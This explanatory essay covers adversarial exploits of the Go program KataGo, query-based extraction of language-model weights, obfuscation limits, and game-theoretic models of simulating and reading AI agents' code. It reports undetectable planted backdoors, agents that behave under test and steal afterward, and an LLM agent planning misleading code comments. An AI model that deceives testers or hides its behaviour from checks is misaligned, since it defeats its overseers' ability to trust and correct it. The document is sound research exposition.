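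An agent's results against ordinary opponents don't show how it would do against a rival that had practiced against a copy of it. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) found that agents for a digital card game could be closely matched head to head and still be 28 percentage points apart against a program trained to beat them, though it compared only one training run per agent. Finding an agent's weaknesses doesn't always require training an adversary. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a search method that needs no training to find situations an agent handles badly, whatever the agent's architecture.

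### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this defence and two others would also stop new adversaries that could query the defended program.

One new adversary beat KataGo's December 2023 version in 91% of games at a moderate search setting. It used a different trick and 6% as much computing power as KataGo's training. Another adversary used a larger ring of stones to beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move.

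Tseng and colleagues also put KataGo through nine rounds of training, each against an adversary that had learned to beat the previous version. The final version could beat all the earlier adversaries. A new adversary, using less than 5% as much computing power, won 81% of games against it at 512 steps per move, but only 4% at 4,096 steps. A ninth-round adversary that used 26% as much computing power won 42% of games at 65,536 steps. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which handles information from across the board differently. The transformer version lost 78% of games to an adversary that had trained against it.

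Defending against a fixed attack took little effort compared with finding a new one. An owner therefore has a reason to keep the latest version away from rivals, because an attack designed for the old version may fail and rivals can't practise against the new one. Similarly, in *GPT-Red* (2026), training language models against attackers that kept adapting made the models more resistant to unfamiliar attacks, while attackers trained against a fixed model did worse against other models.

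More recent work has reduced the ring problem without solving it. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues combined two types of network and cut the measured "attack probability" from 70% to 24% on 24 games supplied by Wang's team. They didn't train a new adversary against the combined network. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (March 2026), KataGo's creator, David Wu, says the program now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong. But it still misjudges some rare configurations, and he says nobody knows how to make neural networks truly reliable on such positions.

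In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, won two of three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz, in *go lives*, that the ring trick had played no part and that its obvious forms no longer work. Morse believes that many other weaknesses exist but are harder for people to understand. Shin did benefit from KataGo being public, because in the second game he played a long, complicated opening whose correct moves he had memorised from it. But Ke Jie, a former world champion, said in August that deliberately absurd play can beat the best programs. The report of this on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), doesn't identify a current version, and Ke may have been describing the older attack.

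### Rebuilding a model from its answers

A rival that can't get a copy of an agent may still be able to imitate it by recording its answers to many queries and training a model to reproduce them. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019) demonstrated this with models based on BERT, an early language model from Google. The method worked even when the queries were mostly meaningless strings of random words, though more realistic queries worked better.

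An imitation like this copies behaviour without recovering the original weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) showed that queries could also recover some of the weights. For less than $20, the researchers extracted essentially the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, but none of the other layers. They estimated that extracting the same layer from the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then restricted the features that made this possible.

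A rival in a negotiation would probably find an imitation of the agent more useful than an exact copy of one layer, because the rival can practise on the imitation. But an imitation is least reliable in situations unlike those in the queries used to build it, and the Go results suggest that a weakness found in one program often won't carry over automatically to another.

Rivals can query an agent even if its code never leaves its owner's server. If the bicycle seller's agent will haggle with anyone as often as they like, each conversation is a query to an agent that is using the seller's private instructions. The owner can reduce this risk by limiting how often the same party can start a new negotiation, if the marketplace can identify the parties.

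### Scrambling the code

An owner who has to hand over a program might obfuscate it first, rewriting it so that it does the same thing but is harder to understand. Ideally, anything a rival could feasibly work out from the obfuscated code, it could also work out by running the program and looking at the outputs.

In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. Their proof constructs programs that defeat any obfuscator. In simplified form, such a program contains two long passwords and a secret, and does two things:

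- If it receives the first password, it returns the second.
- If it receives another program, it runs that program on the first password. If the result is the second password, it reveals the secret.

A program can be written to return a second password when it receives a first, and to reveal a secret when it receives any program that does the same. A rival who can only send inputs would have to guess a password, which is infeasible if the passwords are long. But a rival who has the code can give the program a copy of itself. However scrambled the copy is, it still returns the second password when it receives the first, so the program reveals the secret.

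This example is contrived, and the theorem doesn't rule out sealing particular kinds of program. But it means an owner can't rely on a general tool to seal whatever program they put into it.

Barak and colleagues also defined a weaker goal, called indistinguishability obfuscation. It applies to any two programs of the same length that give the same output for every input. If the obfuscator scrambles one of them, no feasible computation can determine which one it started with. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build such an obfuscator, relying only on well-studied assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. Their construction is theoretical and far too slow for a large neural network.

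Suppose the bicycle seller could scramble her agent's code. One version of the agent might contain the rule "accept $50 or more", while another contains a list of prices with "yes" or "no" beside each. If the two versions are the same length and always behave alike, scrambling hides which one she used, but it doesn't hide the $50 minimum. If the buyer knows that the minimum is a whole number of dollars from $1 to $75, he can find it by making test offers to fresh copies of the agent. Each answer rules out about half of the remaining prices, so he needs at most seven tests. If the program also contains its random seed, he can learn its random choices too.

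A rival who can run a program can observe its behaviour even if the code is scrambled. To hide a policy, the owner therefore has to stop rivals from running the program or keep secret something its behaviour depends on, such as private instructions, a memory of earlier dealings or a source of randomness.

Even if the seller keeps her agent's instructions secret, a buyer who has its program may be able to infer something about them. Suppose he thinks her minimum price is equally likely to be $50 or $60. He runs the program with each minimum and finds that it opens at $75 in 80% of runs with the $50 minimum and 20% of runs with the $60 minimum. If her real agent then opens at $75, he can conclude there is an 80% chance that her minimum is $50. As with the smuggler's landings, the agent's actions reveal less if they depend less on the secret.

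### A secret key or a secret design

Cryptographers usually prefer to keep a small secret and assume everything else will become known. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist, argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the system. Its security should depend on a key that users can easily change. A leaked key is quick to replace, but a leaked design may affect everyone who uses it and take years to replace. Publishing a design also lets outsiders find faults that its makers missed.

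Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. For an AI agent, the key might be its reservation value or its next random draw. Cepheus, a poker program whose strategy is public, comes close to this ideal.

The comparison with ciphers doesn't fully apply to KataGo, because its mistakes with rings are part of its policy and a new random seed wouldn't remove them. Hiding an agent's design can make undiscovered weaknesses like these harder to find. The adversary's low win rates against programs it hadn't practised on suggest that such secrecy has some value.

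But secrecy also keeps out people who would help fix the program. Morse describes an online community that welcomes examples of KataGo's mistakes to use in training. FineArt and Golaxy kept their code private and still had the ring weakness. An owner can follow Kerckhoffs by testing an agent as if rivals already had its design, and still keep the design private to slow them down.

### What a hidden program can't prove

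Hiding a program makes it harder for its owner to make a deal. Alice, the saver offered an AI assistant to manage her money, stands to gain $25,000 if it is honest and lose $100,000 if it steals. If she can't inspect it, she can expect to benefit from accepting only if she thinks it is more than 80% likely to be honest, because at 80% her expected gain (0.8 × $25,000) equals her expected loss (0.2 × $100,000), and the company's word alone won't persuade her that it is.

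Letting her run a scrambled copy would help only a little. She could test it in every situation she thought of, but it might still be set to steal when it receives one particular input. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model that sorts inputs into categories can plant an exception that no feasible amount of testing will find. For some simple types of model, even someone with the weights can't detect it.

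An honest company could offer a deposit or point to its record. If it can do neither and keeps the program secret, Alice has good reason to decline, and the company loses the deal.

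## When one agent can pay to predict another

Alice turns down the AI money manager as long as its program stays secret. Suppose the company gives her part of the code. She can then pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and find out exactly what it will do with her savings, or she can skip the check. Kovařík and colleagues built their 2023 paper around this choice, which is about the simplest case for studying whether an agent gains or loses when someone can predict it.

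They call it a simulation game. Take any two-player game and give one player, the simulator, an extra option: pay a cost c, learn the other player's exact action b, and make the best reply to it. This option gives the simulator a payoff of

(max over a of u(a, b)) − c,

where u(a, b) is what the simulator gets by playing a against b. The simulated player knows that the option exists, but either doesn't find out whether the simulator has used it or can't react.

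### Checking before trusting

The extra option adds a third row to Alice's game. Each pair gives her payoff first, in thousands of dollars.

| | Assistant is honest | Assistant steals |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice declines | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates it | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Alice and the company both have to randomise, like the software vendor and its customer, because they can't settle into always checking and always being honest. If Alice were sure of the company's honesty, she would save $7,000 by trusting it blindly, and if she always trusted it blindly, it would steal.

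Alice needs to check often enough that theft earns the company no more than honesty. Honesty earns the company 25 whether or not she checks. Theft earns it 150 if she doesn't check and nothing if she does. If she checks with probability s, the two are equal when 150(1 − s) = 25, so s = 5/6. She trusts the assistant without checking in the remaining sixth of cases.

The company steals just often enough to make checking worth its cost of 7. A check saves Alice 100 whenever it uncovers a theft, so if the company steals with probability d, she is indifferent between checking and trusting blindly when 100d = 7, or d = 7%. She then averages 0.93 × 25 − 7 = 16.25, and the company averages 25. Without simulation, both get nothing. Alice still loses her savings in about one deal in 86, when the company steals and she has trusted it without checking.

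The option to simulate makes a good outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the old outcome is still an equilibrium. If Alice thinks the company will steal at least 72% of the time, checking is too unlikely to lead to a deal to be worth $7,000. She declines without checking, and the company has no reason to change because it gets nothing whatever it does.

### Why cheaper checks are not more frequent

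If the programmer's fee fell, the company would change how often it steals, but Alice would check as often as before. Her rate of checking depends only on the company's payoffs, which the fee doesn't affect.

| Cost of a check | Alice checks | Company steals | Alice averages | Company averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5 times in 6 | 1% | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 5 times in 6 | 7% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
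| $15,000 | 5 times in 6 | 15% | $6,250 | $25,000 |

Above $20,000, the arrangement no longer works, because the company would have to steal so often to make checking worthwhile that Alice would be better off declining. She would need to check less often if theft brought the company less, and only half the time if it brought $50,000.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for every simulation game. Each game has a finite number of breakpoints, the costs at which its equilibria change abruptly. As the cost varies between two neighbouring breakpoints, the players can stay in equilibrium with the simulator's strategy fixed and the simulated player's action probabilities changing linearly with the cost.

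The company therefore has good reason to bring the cost of analysing its assistant below $20,000, but gains nothing by reducing it further. In their follow-up paper, Kovařík and colleagues doubt that simulation could be truly free even if Alice were paid to do the check, because she would be tempted to check carelessly and keep some of the money.

Alice keeps checking because the company occasionally steals, and she wouldn't pay to confirm what she already knew. In the games that Morgan and Várdy studied, the first mover has one clearly best action and can't resist taking it, so the second mover has no reason to pay to observe it. Their earlier paper, *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (2005), points out that games with a short list of actions are different. Várdy had shown in 2004 that commitment in those games loses its value if the players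 use only pure strategies, but regains it if they can mix strategies and the cost of observing is low enough.

The 2005 paper also describes a case where looking is still worthwhile even though the first mover does the same thing every time. A long jumper who knows how hard a rival tried still doesn't know how far the rival jumped. Similarly, Alice could have a reason to check on a company that never steals if its assistants sometimes lose money through faults.

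### Who wants simulation to be cheap

Alice and the company both gain because only a lack of trust stops them from cooperating. Kovařík and colleagues define a generalised trust game as one in which both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the player who can be simulated could first commit publicly to a single action. They prove that in such a game, sufficiently cheap simulation always creates an equilibrium that is strictly better for both players than any equilibrium without simulation. The proof assumes that when the simulator has several equally good replies, the other player doesn't care which one it picks.

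The argument is similar to the one in Alice's case. The simulated player mostly plays the action it would have committed to. It must have a tempting alternative, since otherwise the good outcome would already have been an equilibrium. The simulator checks often enough to make that alternative unprofitable, and the probability that the simulated player chooses it shrinks to zero as c does.

Outcomes differ in other games. The next table lists payoffs in five games, with the simulator's payoff first. Where a game has several equilibria, the column for nearly free simulation shows one in which the simulator sometimes simulates.

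| Game | Simulation too expensive to use | Simulation nearly free | Who wants it cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | 0, 0 | 25, 25 | Both |
| Guess the number, 1 to 10 | −0.8, 0.8 | 1, −1 | Simulator |
| Commitment game | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | Simulated player |
| Joint project with a password | 100, 100 | 0, 0 | Neither |
| Joint project or rigged game | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Neither, but both want a middling cost |

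**Guess the number.** As in any zero-sum game, only the simulator can gain from simulation. A seeker who pays a fee c to see the hider's number wins 1 − c instead of losing 0.8 on average, so the seeker should be willing to pay up to 1.8. At a fee of 1.5, the seeker loses 0.5, the hider loses 1, and the fee is wasted. The seeker still pays because guessing blindly would be worse.

**The commitment game.** Here simulation hurts the simulator, although nobody forces it to simulate.

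| | Other player goes left | Other player goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator goes up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator goes down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player always prefers left, so the simulator replies with down and gets 2. If the other player expects the simulator to read its move, it does better by going right, because the simulator's best reply is then up, which gives the other player 2 instead of 1. The other player therefore benefits from having its move seen, as does the chip maker that moves first.

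The simulator can still end up worse off when it has to pay a small fee to simulate. At a cost of 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which it simulates half the time and otherwise goes up, while the other player goes left 5% of the time. The simulator averages 0.95 and the other player 2. The original outcome, in which the simulator gets 2 and the other player 1, also remains an equilibrium. It disappears if someone pays the simulator to simulate, because the simulator then always simulates.

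In Chicken, letting one driver pay to predict the other has a similar effect, although a predicting driver who would have swerved anyway loses nothing. Paid simulation helps both players in games of pure coordination. If two friends only want to end up at the same café, and one can predict where the other is going, they no longer miss each other or meet at the worse café out of habit.

In the password example, Alice and Bob earn 100 each from a joint project, and Bob has a four-letter password. If Alice guesses it correctly, she ends up with 200 and Bob with −10. If she guesses wrong, she goes to jail, a payoff of −999. She doesn't try because there are 456,976 possible passwords.

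If Alice can read Bob's choice of password by simulating him for less than 100, she profits by stealing from him. Bob foresees this and is reluctant to work with her. When simulation costs 20, in equilibrium Bob agrees to the project only one time in five, and Alice simulates him ten times in eleven. Bob averages zero and Alice averages 20, a fifth of what she would earn if she couldn't read his choice. The cheaper it is to simulate him, the less she earns, so she would pay to make his password unreadable.

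**A moderate cost.** In the last game, Alice first decides whether to play. If she does, Bob chooses between the joint project and a guessing game that favours him, in which he picks a number from a huge range and wins 150 from her unless she guesses it. If she can't predict him, he would choose the guessing game, so she stays out. If she can predict him for free, she would win 150 from him in the guessing game and steal his profits in the joint project, so he stays out.

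Suppose simulating Bob costs Alice 101. Compared with trusting him, simulating gains her 300 if he has chosen the rigged game but only 100 if he has chosen the joint project, so she would pay to protect herself from the rigged game, but the price is slightly too high if her only gain is from exploiting him in the joint project. In equilibrium, Alice simulates a quarter of the time and Bob chooses the rigged game once in 200. She averages 98.75 and he averages about 75. Bob's average is lower because Alice must decide whether to simulate before she knows which game he has chosen, and once she has paid, she exploits him if it is the joint project.

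Bob would do better if he stood to lose more in the rigged game. If he lost 350 when she read his number, she could deter him by simulating him one time in eight, and his average payoff would rise to 87.5.

### When the simulator sees only the odds

Alice's programmer could predict even the assistant's random choices. The follow-up by Kovařík and colleagues drops this assumption, so a simulator learns only the probability of each action.

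This trust game has different sums. Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000, which it can use to make a profit of $40,000. If the robot is honest, Alice and Bob get $20,000 each. If it steals the loan, she loses $100,000 and he gains $100,000. Analysing the robot costs Alice $2,000. If the analysis revealed the robot's exact move, the reasoning of the first trust game would apply. Bob would steal 2% of the time and Alice would check 80% of the time. On average, Alice would gain $17,600 and Bob $20,000.

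Now suppose she can see only the odds, and Bob is about to send a robot that is always honest.

1. He considers making it honest 99% of the time. If Alice analyses it, she still expects 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 100 = 18.8 from lending, so she lends. Bob's average rises from 20 to 20.8.
2. The same reasoning applies at 98%, at 97% and so on. If the robot is honest with probability q, Alice expects 20q − 100(1 − q) from lending. This covers the cost of her analysis as long as q is at least 102/120, or 85%.
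3. Bob can go lower still. By the time Alice decides whether to lend, she has already paid for the analysis and can't get the money back. She lends as long as she expects to lose nothing further, which means that q is at least 100/120, or 83.3%.
4. At 83.3%, Bob averages 33.3. Alice averages zero from the loan and has spent 2 on the analysis.

Alice can work this out too, so she won't pay for an analysis. But if she doesn't analyse the robot, Bob's best choice is one that always steals, so she refuses to lend and neither of them gains anything.

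Bob can't do this to a simulator who foresees exact moves, because she refuses the loan whenever the robot is about to steal. Alice would also be safe if she could commit to rejecting any robot that ever steals. But both papers assume that a simulator makes the best reply to whatever she finds, and the best reply to a robot that is honest 99% of the time is to lend.

Bob in effect uses Alice's analysis to commit to his odds, much as the software vendor committed to its inspection rate by announcing it. The customer lost nothing by that announcement, but Alice would lose what she paid for the analysis, so she doesn't run it and Bob's commitment never takes effect.

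Kovařík and colleagues prove that the failure extends to every game in which the simulated player sees the simulator's move before making its own, as a robot that already holds the money does. Such a player can adopt a policy of treating the simulator badly unless she makes the move it wants. Even when she makes that move, the policy leaves her with no more than she could have guaranteed herself anyway. She then has no reason to pay to simulate, so the ability to simulate can't create an equilibrium that is better for both.

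### A second-best option restores the deal

Suppose Alice can also trust Bob partially. For example, she could register the business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks, leaving less profit to share and less for the robot to steal. The robot mustn't be able to tell which arrangement she has chosen.

| | Robot is honest | Robot steals |
|---|---|---|
| Full trust | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Partial trust | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
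| No loan | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Bob can again lower his robot's honesty a little at a time, but he now has to stop sooner. Alice prefers full trust to partial trust only if

20q − 100(1 − q) ≥ 10q − 25(1 − q),

which simplifies to 10q ≥ 75(1 − q), so q must be at least 75/85, or 88.2%. Below that she switches to partial trust, and Bob's income drops sharply. At 88.2% he averages 29.4 from full trust and she averages 5.9, which is enough to pay for the analysis.

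Bob can't send this robot every time, since Alice would then stop checking. In equilibrium, he sends it 92% of the time and a robot that always steals the other 8%. Alice analyses the robot 31% of the time, then gives full trust to the 88.2% robot and refuses the one that always steals. When she doesn't analyse it, she gives partial trust. The 8% comes from the same calculation as before. A check saves her 25 whenever it finds the robot that always steals, so its expected saving is 25 × 0.08 = 2.

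After paying for her checks, Alice averages about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2, both better than with no loan. They would do better still if she could foresee exact moves, since the equilibrium that gives them 17.6 and 20 exists in this game too. Hiding the random draw removes most of Alice's gain and leaves Bob slightly worse off.

Partial trust helps because it offers a better ratio of gain to loss than full trust, 10 to 25 rather than 20 to 100. Lending half the money wouldn't help, because it would halve both Alice's gain and her loss, and Bob could still reduce her payoff to zero. The general theorem requires an option with a better ratio, and it requires full trust to be valuable enough to Bob that he won't settle for less in order to steal more often.

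The follow-up paper finds a second kind of game in which seeing the odds helps both sides. Alice and Bob must pick the same venture out of several before the question of trust arises, and they prefer different ones. Bob mostly picks Alice's favourite but sometimes picks his own, which gives her a reason to check which one he has picked. This equilibrium is fragile. If Bob picked his own favourite slightly too often, Alice would always check, so he would always pick his favourite, and she would then have no reason to check. Both would then drop out.

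### Private randomness and the password

Kovařík and colleagues combine the two effects in one game. They take the partial-trust game, let each player stay out altogether, and add a password that protects whatever Bob earns. The penalty for a wrong guess is twice the prize for a right one, so three possible passwords are enough to deter blind guessing. If Alice can easily foresee exact moves, she will rob Bob of anything he earns, so he almost always stays out. If she can see only the odds of each move, the hidden draw that lets Bob's robot steal one time in six also keeps his password safe, and both can profit from the loan.

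Bob would do best if Alice could predict whether his robot will steal but not which password it will choose. He could try to arrange this by having the robot choose the password randomly but decide whether to steal without any randomness. Alice would need to be able to verify that he had done so.

### No general test

Both papers prove that it is hard, in general, to tell whether simulation will help in a given game. In the 2023 paper, Kovařík and colleagues ask whether simulation creates a new equilibrium that leaves each player at least as well off as every old one. The follow-up, where the simulator sees only the odds, covers the question of whether simulation creates an equilibrium that beats every old one, judged separately by both players' payoffs, either player's alone, measures of the total, and the payoff of whoever does worse. A fast general method for answering any of these questions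 would also solve a large family of problems in scheduling, routing and logic that have no known fast solution.

Tuning the cost of prediction can be just as complicated. In a version of the café game with n cafés, the equilibria can change abruptly at 2ⁿ or more different costs, which is more than a million for twenty cafés.

These results describe the worst cases among large games, but the 2023 paper also identifies an easier case. A computer can find every equilibrium in time proportional to the size of the payoff table if the payoffs contain no ties or other special coincidences, the fee for simulating is low, and the simulator can foresee exact moves. In each of these equilibria, each player uses either one action or a mix of two. Two agents facing a game like Alice's could therefore work out beforehand whether they want simulation to be possible.

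### What the models leave out

Both papers assume that a simulation is always right. The first trust game would still work with some errors, but not many. If Alice's programmer missed one theft in ten, she would have to check about 93% of the time instead of 83%. If the programmer missed more than one theft in six, the company would average more than 25 by stealing even if she always checked, so there would be no deal.

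The program Alice tests must be the same one that will manage her money. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other side might supply fake code or change the code after sharing it. A company with trade secrets may also be unwilling to share its code at all.

The assistant must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real thing, which may become harder to ensure as agents grow more capable. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) works through an example. An agent gets 1 for investing a user's money and 3 for stealing it. The user runs it once in simulation and refuses to use it if it steals there, in which case it gets nothing. If the agent can't tell the two situations apart and steals with probability p in each, it averages

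(1 − p)(1 + 2p).

This is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 9/8. An agent that could tell the simulation from the real interaction would behave in the simulation, steal afterwards and get 3, so the test would be useless.

This test is also weaker than either kind of simulation in the two trust games. The agent makes a fresh random choice each time, so one run reveals neither its odds of stealing nor its next move. More runs help, since with two the agent averages (1 − p)²(1 + 2p), which is highest when it never steals. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) studies problems of this kind, in which an agent may face several tests in a row. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests must account for AI systems that understand their circumstances.

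Finally, only one player can simulate the other in these models. One-sided simulation doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a suspect will testify whatever the other does and so has no reason to find out the other's choice.

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) describes two AI agents that watch simulated copies of themselves play the Prisoner's Dilemma before they play it for real. The real agents defect even if the copies cooperate, because each agent, having watched a simulation, knows that it is not in one and that its own choice can no longer influence the other's. The paper also considers nesting simulations inside one another so that the agents are unsure whether they are real. Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate more directly.

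## Programs that read each other before acting

Both suspects in the Prisoner's Dilemma testify and get a payoff of 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both stayed silent. Suppose each suspect leaves the decision to a computer program, and each program receives the other's code before it chooses. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that the suspects can then stay silent without needing to trust each other.

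Both suspects submit the same short program, which stays silent if the other program is an exact copy of itself and testifies otherwise. The programs match, so each suspect gets a payoff of 2. A suspect who submits anything else faces a program that testifies, and gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

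Mutual transparency lets both suspects stay silent here without relying on reputation, a court or a second meeting. Publishing the program is safe because it stays silent only when facing a copy that will also stay silent, so its owner gets a payoff of at least 1 against any program. If the code were hidden, each suspect would do better to swap in a program that always testifies.

Exact matching is fragile, because the owners have to agree on one text beforehand and a single extra space would make both programs testify. The programs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) instead look for a proof that the other program will cooperate, however it is written. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) offers a simpler program, which stays silent with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two of these meet,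 each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after about 20 steps on average and both stay silent. A program that always testifies would get only 1.1 on average against one of these.

This method works less well in larger groups. With three players, each program has to simulate two others, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that new simulations then start faster than old ones end. Even with two players, Oesterheld's programs can't support every outcome that Tennenholtz's can.

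### Old equilibria and new demands

A program that can read the other's code can still ignore it. If both suspects submit programs that always testify, neither suspect can gain by switching programs, because the other's program will testify regardless. The same argument applies to every pure-strategy equilibrium of any game, so all of them remain equilibria when programs can read each other.

Readable programs also add equilibria, many of them lopsided. *Program equilibria and discounted computation time* (2009) summarises Tennenholtz's main theorem, under which programs can support in equilibrium any outcome the players could reach by choosing their own mixed strategies, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, one program could testify 40% of the time while the other always stays silent. The first suspect then averages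 2.4 and the second 1.2. The second suspect accepts this because the first program will always testify if the second suspect submits any other code.

The second suspect is still better off than when both testify, because the payoff in the original equilibrium, 1, is also the most that a suspect can guarantee itself. In other games a player may have much more to lose.

Suppose two courier firms can each save $50 a day by sharing a van. Their agents simultaneously decide whether to share and how much, if anything, to pay the other firm. When neither agent can read the other, both share and neither pays, because a payment cannot influence the other agent's decision.

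If the agents can read each other's code, the first firm can submit a program that shares the van only if the other program consists of the single instruction "share and pay $40". The second firm's best reply is to submit that instruction. The first firm then gets $90 and the second gets $10, down from $50. Neither can gain by switching programs, because $90 is the most the first firm can get from a partner that always shares and pays $40, and the second firm gets nothing with any other program.

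Carrying out the threat not to share would cost the first firm $50. The threat is still believable because the second firm can read the program, which won't reconsider. But the second firm could make the same demand. If both do, neither program offers the $40 that the other requires, and the van stays in the garage. If both submit the $40 offer, the payments cancel out and each firm keeps $50.

| | Second firm offers $40 | Second firm demands $40 |
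|---|---|---|
| First firm offers $40 | 50, 50 | 10, 90 |
| First firm demands $40 | 90, 10 | 0, 0 |

The firms' choice of programs is now a game of Chicken. If they have no way to settle who should give in, there is an equilibrium in which each makes the demand 80% of the time. They then fail to share on 64% of days and save an average of $18 each. They could still submit programs that simply share, and keep $50 each, but being able to read each other's code does not lead them to that equilibrium rather than this one.

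### Seeing only part of a program

Agents will often know something about each other without having the full code. Colomban Duclaux and colleagues study this in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. In their model, a program receives a belief about its opponent, which lists the programs the opponent might be running and the probability of each. A transparency map determines which belief each program produces in its opponent. If every program produces the same belief, the players learn nothing and are back in the original game, while full transparency means that each program makes its opponent certain which program it is.

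Their main theorem on partial transparency concerns changes that the other side can't notice. Suppose that, whatever program a player has submitted and whatever belief that program receives, the player could have submitted another that produces the same belief in the opponent but takes any action the player likes. If this is true of both players, the pure program equilibria lead to the same outcomes as the pure equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a suspect could replace a silent program with a lookalike that testifies. The other program would receive the same belief and stay silent, so the suspect would gain from the switch.

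Two agents that know only which model the other runs on may know a great deal about each other, but they can't tell whether the other will cooperate if its owner's hidden instructions can make the model either cooperate or defect. Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing a program has the same weakness if the program can tell the test inputs from real ones.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one unreadable suspect is enough to prevent cooperation. The proof shows that a player who can switch unnoticed must be making its best reply in the original game, which here means testifying. The other suspect must then also testify to avoid getting 0. This fits the finding that one-sided simulation doesn't help the suspects.

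The researchers then tested how much transparency is needed for cooperation, using a library of eight programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, and the others simulate the opponent or search for proofs about it. Each player got a payoff of 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got −1. With full transparency, the equilibria fell into three groups. Both players always cooperated in the first, cooperated 11 times in 18 in the second, and never cooperated in the third.

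To see which of these equilibria a population would reach, they simulated 1,000 random starting mixes of programs, in which programs that earned more than average became more common. All 1,000 ended in full cooperation, although universal defection was also an equilibrium. When they added two programs to the library, one of them written to defect against the main proof-based cooperator, 97.5% of the mixes still ended in full cooperation.

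With partial transparency, each program cooperated only if it believed its opponent was likely enough to be one it would cooperate with. The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this belief removed. Learning which half of the library the opponent came from would remove a third of it. They limited transparency in two ways, making a program easiest to confuse either with those that behaved similarly or with those that had similar code. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium.

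| Probability required before cooperating | Blurred by behaviour | Blurred by code |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 60% | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For programs that required 80% and saw opponents blurred by behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling.

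These thresholds apply to a library of only eight programs, and owners couldn't write a new one to exploit a blurred view. The thresholds also assume one answer to an unsolved problem about the length of certain proofs. Under the other answer, more cautious programs can also cooperate fully in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps between them. Duclaux and colleagues don't claim that more transparency always helps, since it also changes what the programs do.

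### When language models write the programs

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for two games, a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players collect red and blue coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points.

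Both players were agents built on Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model. Each pair played ten matches in a row, and the researchers repeated this ten times. Between matches, each agent could study its opponent's previous program and the results so far, then write a new program. During a match, each program could also read the other's current code. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive when it helped.

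The deceptive and purely self-interested agents took a moderate number of points from the cooperative ones, but the deceptive agents did not beat their opponents by much. According to GPT-4o, which labelled the strategies, deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit weaknesses, while cooperative agents mostly wrote defences. When the researchers simulated populations of the three types, both all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but self-interested agents took over in the Coin Game.

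It is hard to say how much of this was due to readable code. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first match and much less after that, relying instead on past moves. A ten-round game allows tit for tat, in which a player copies the other's last move without needing to read any code. The researchers also didn't run a version with the code hidden.

In a separate test that relied more on the code, two agents built on DeepSeek-V3 each wrote a program for a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with instructions to cooperate if the other program looked similar. They couldn't agree on a text beforehand, so an exact match was unlikely. Over ten runs, they cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. This shows that models can write such programs when told to, but not that they would choose to.

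At least one agent planned to make its code misleading. In the Coin Game, a deceptive agent worked out that its opponent's next move was fully predictable and planned to exploit this. It also planned to add a decoy function and comments describing the program as a slightly improved version of a simple rule. But the program it submitted contained neither, and the code that predicts the opponent's move is easy to see.

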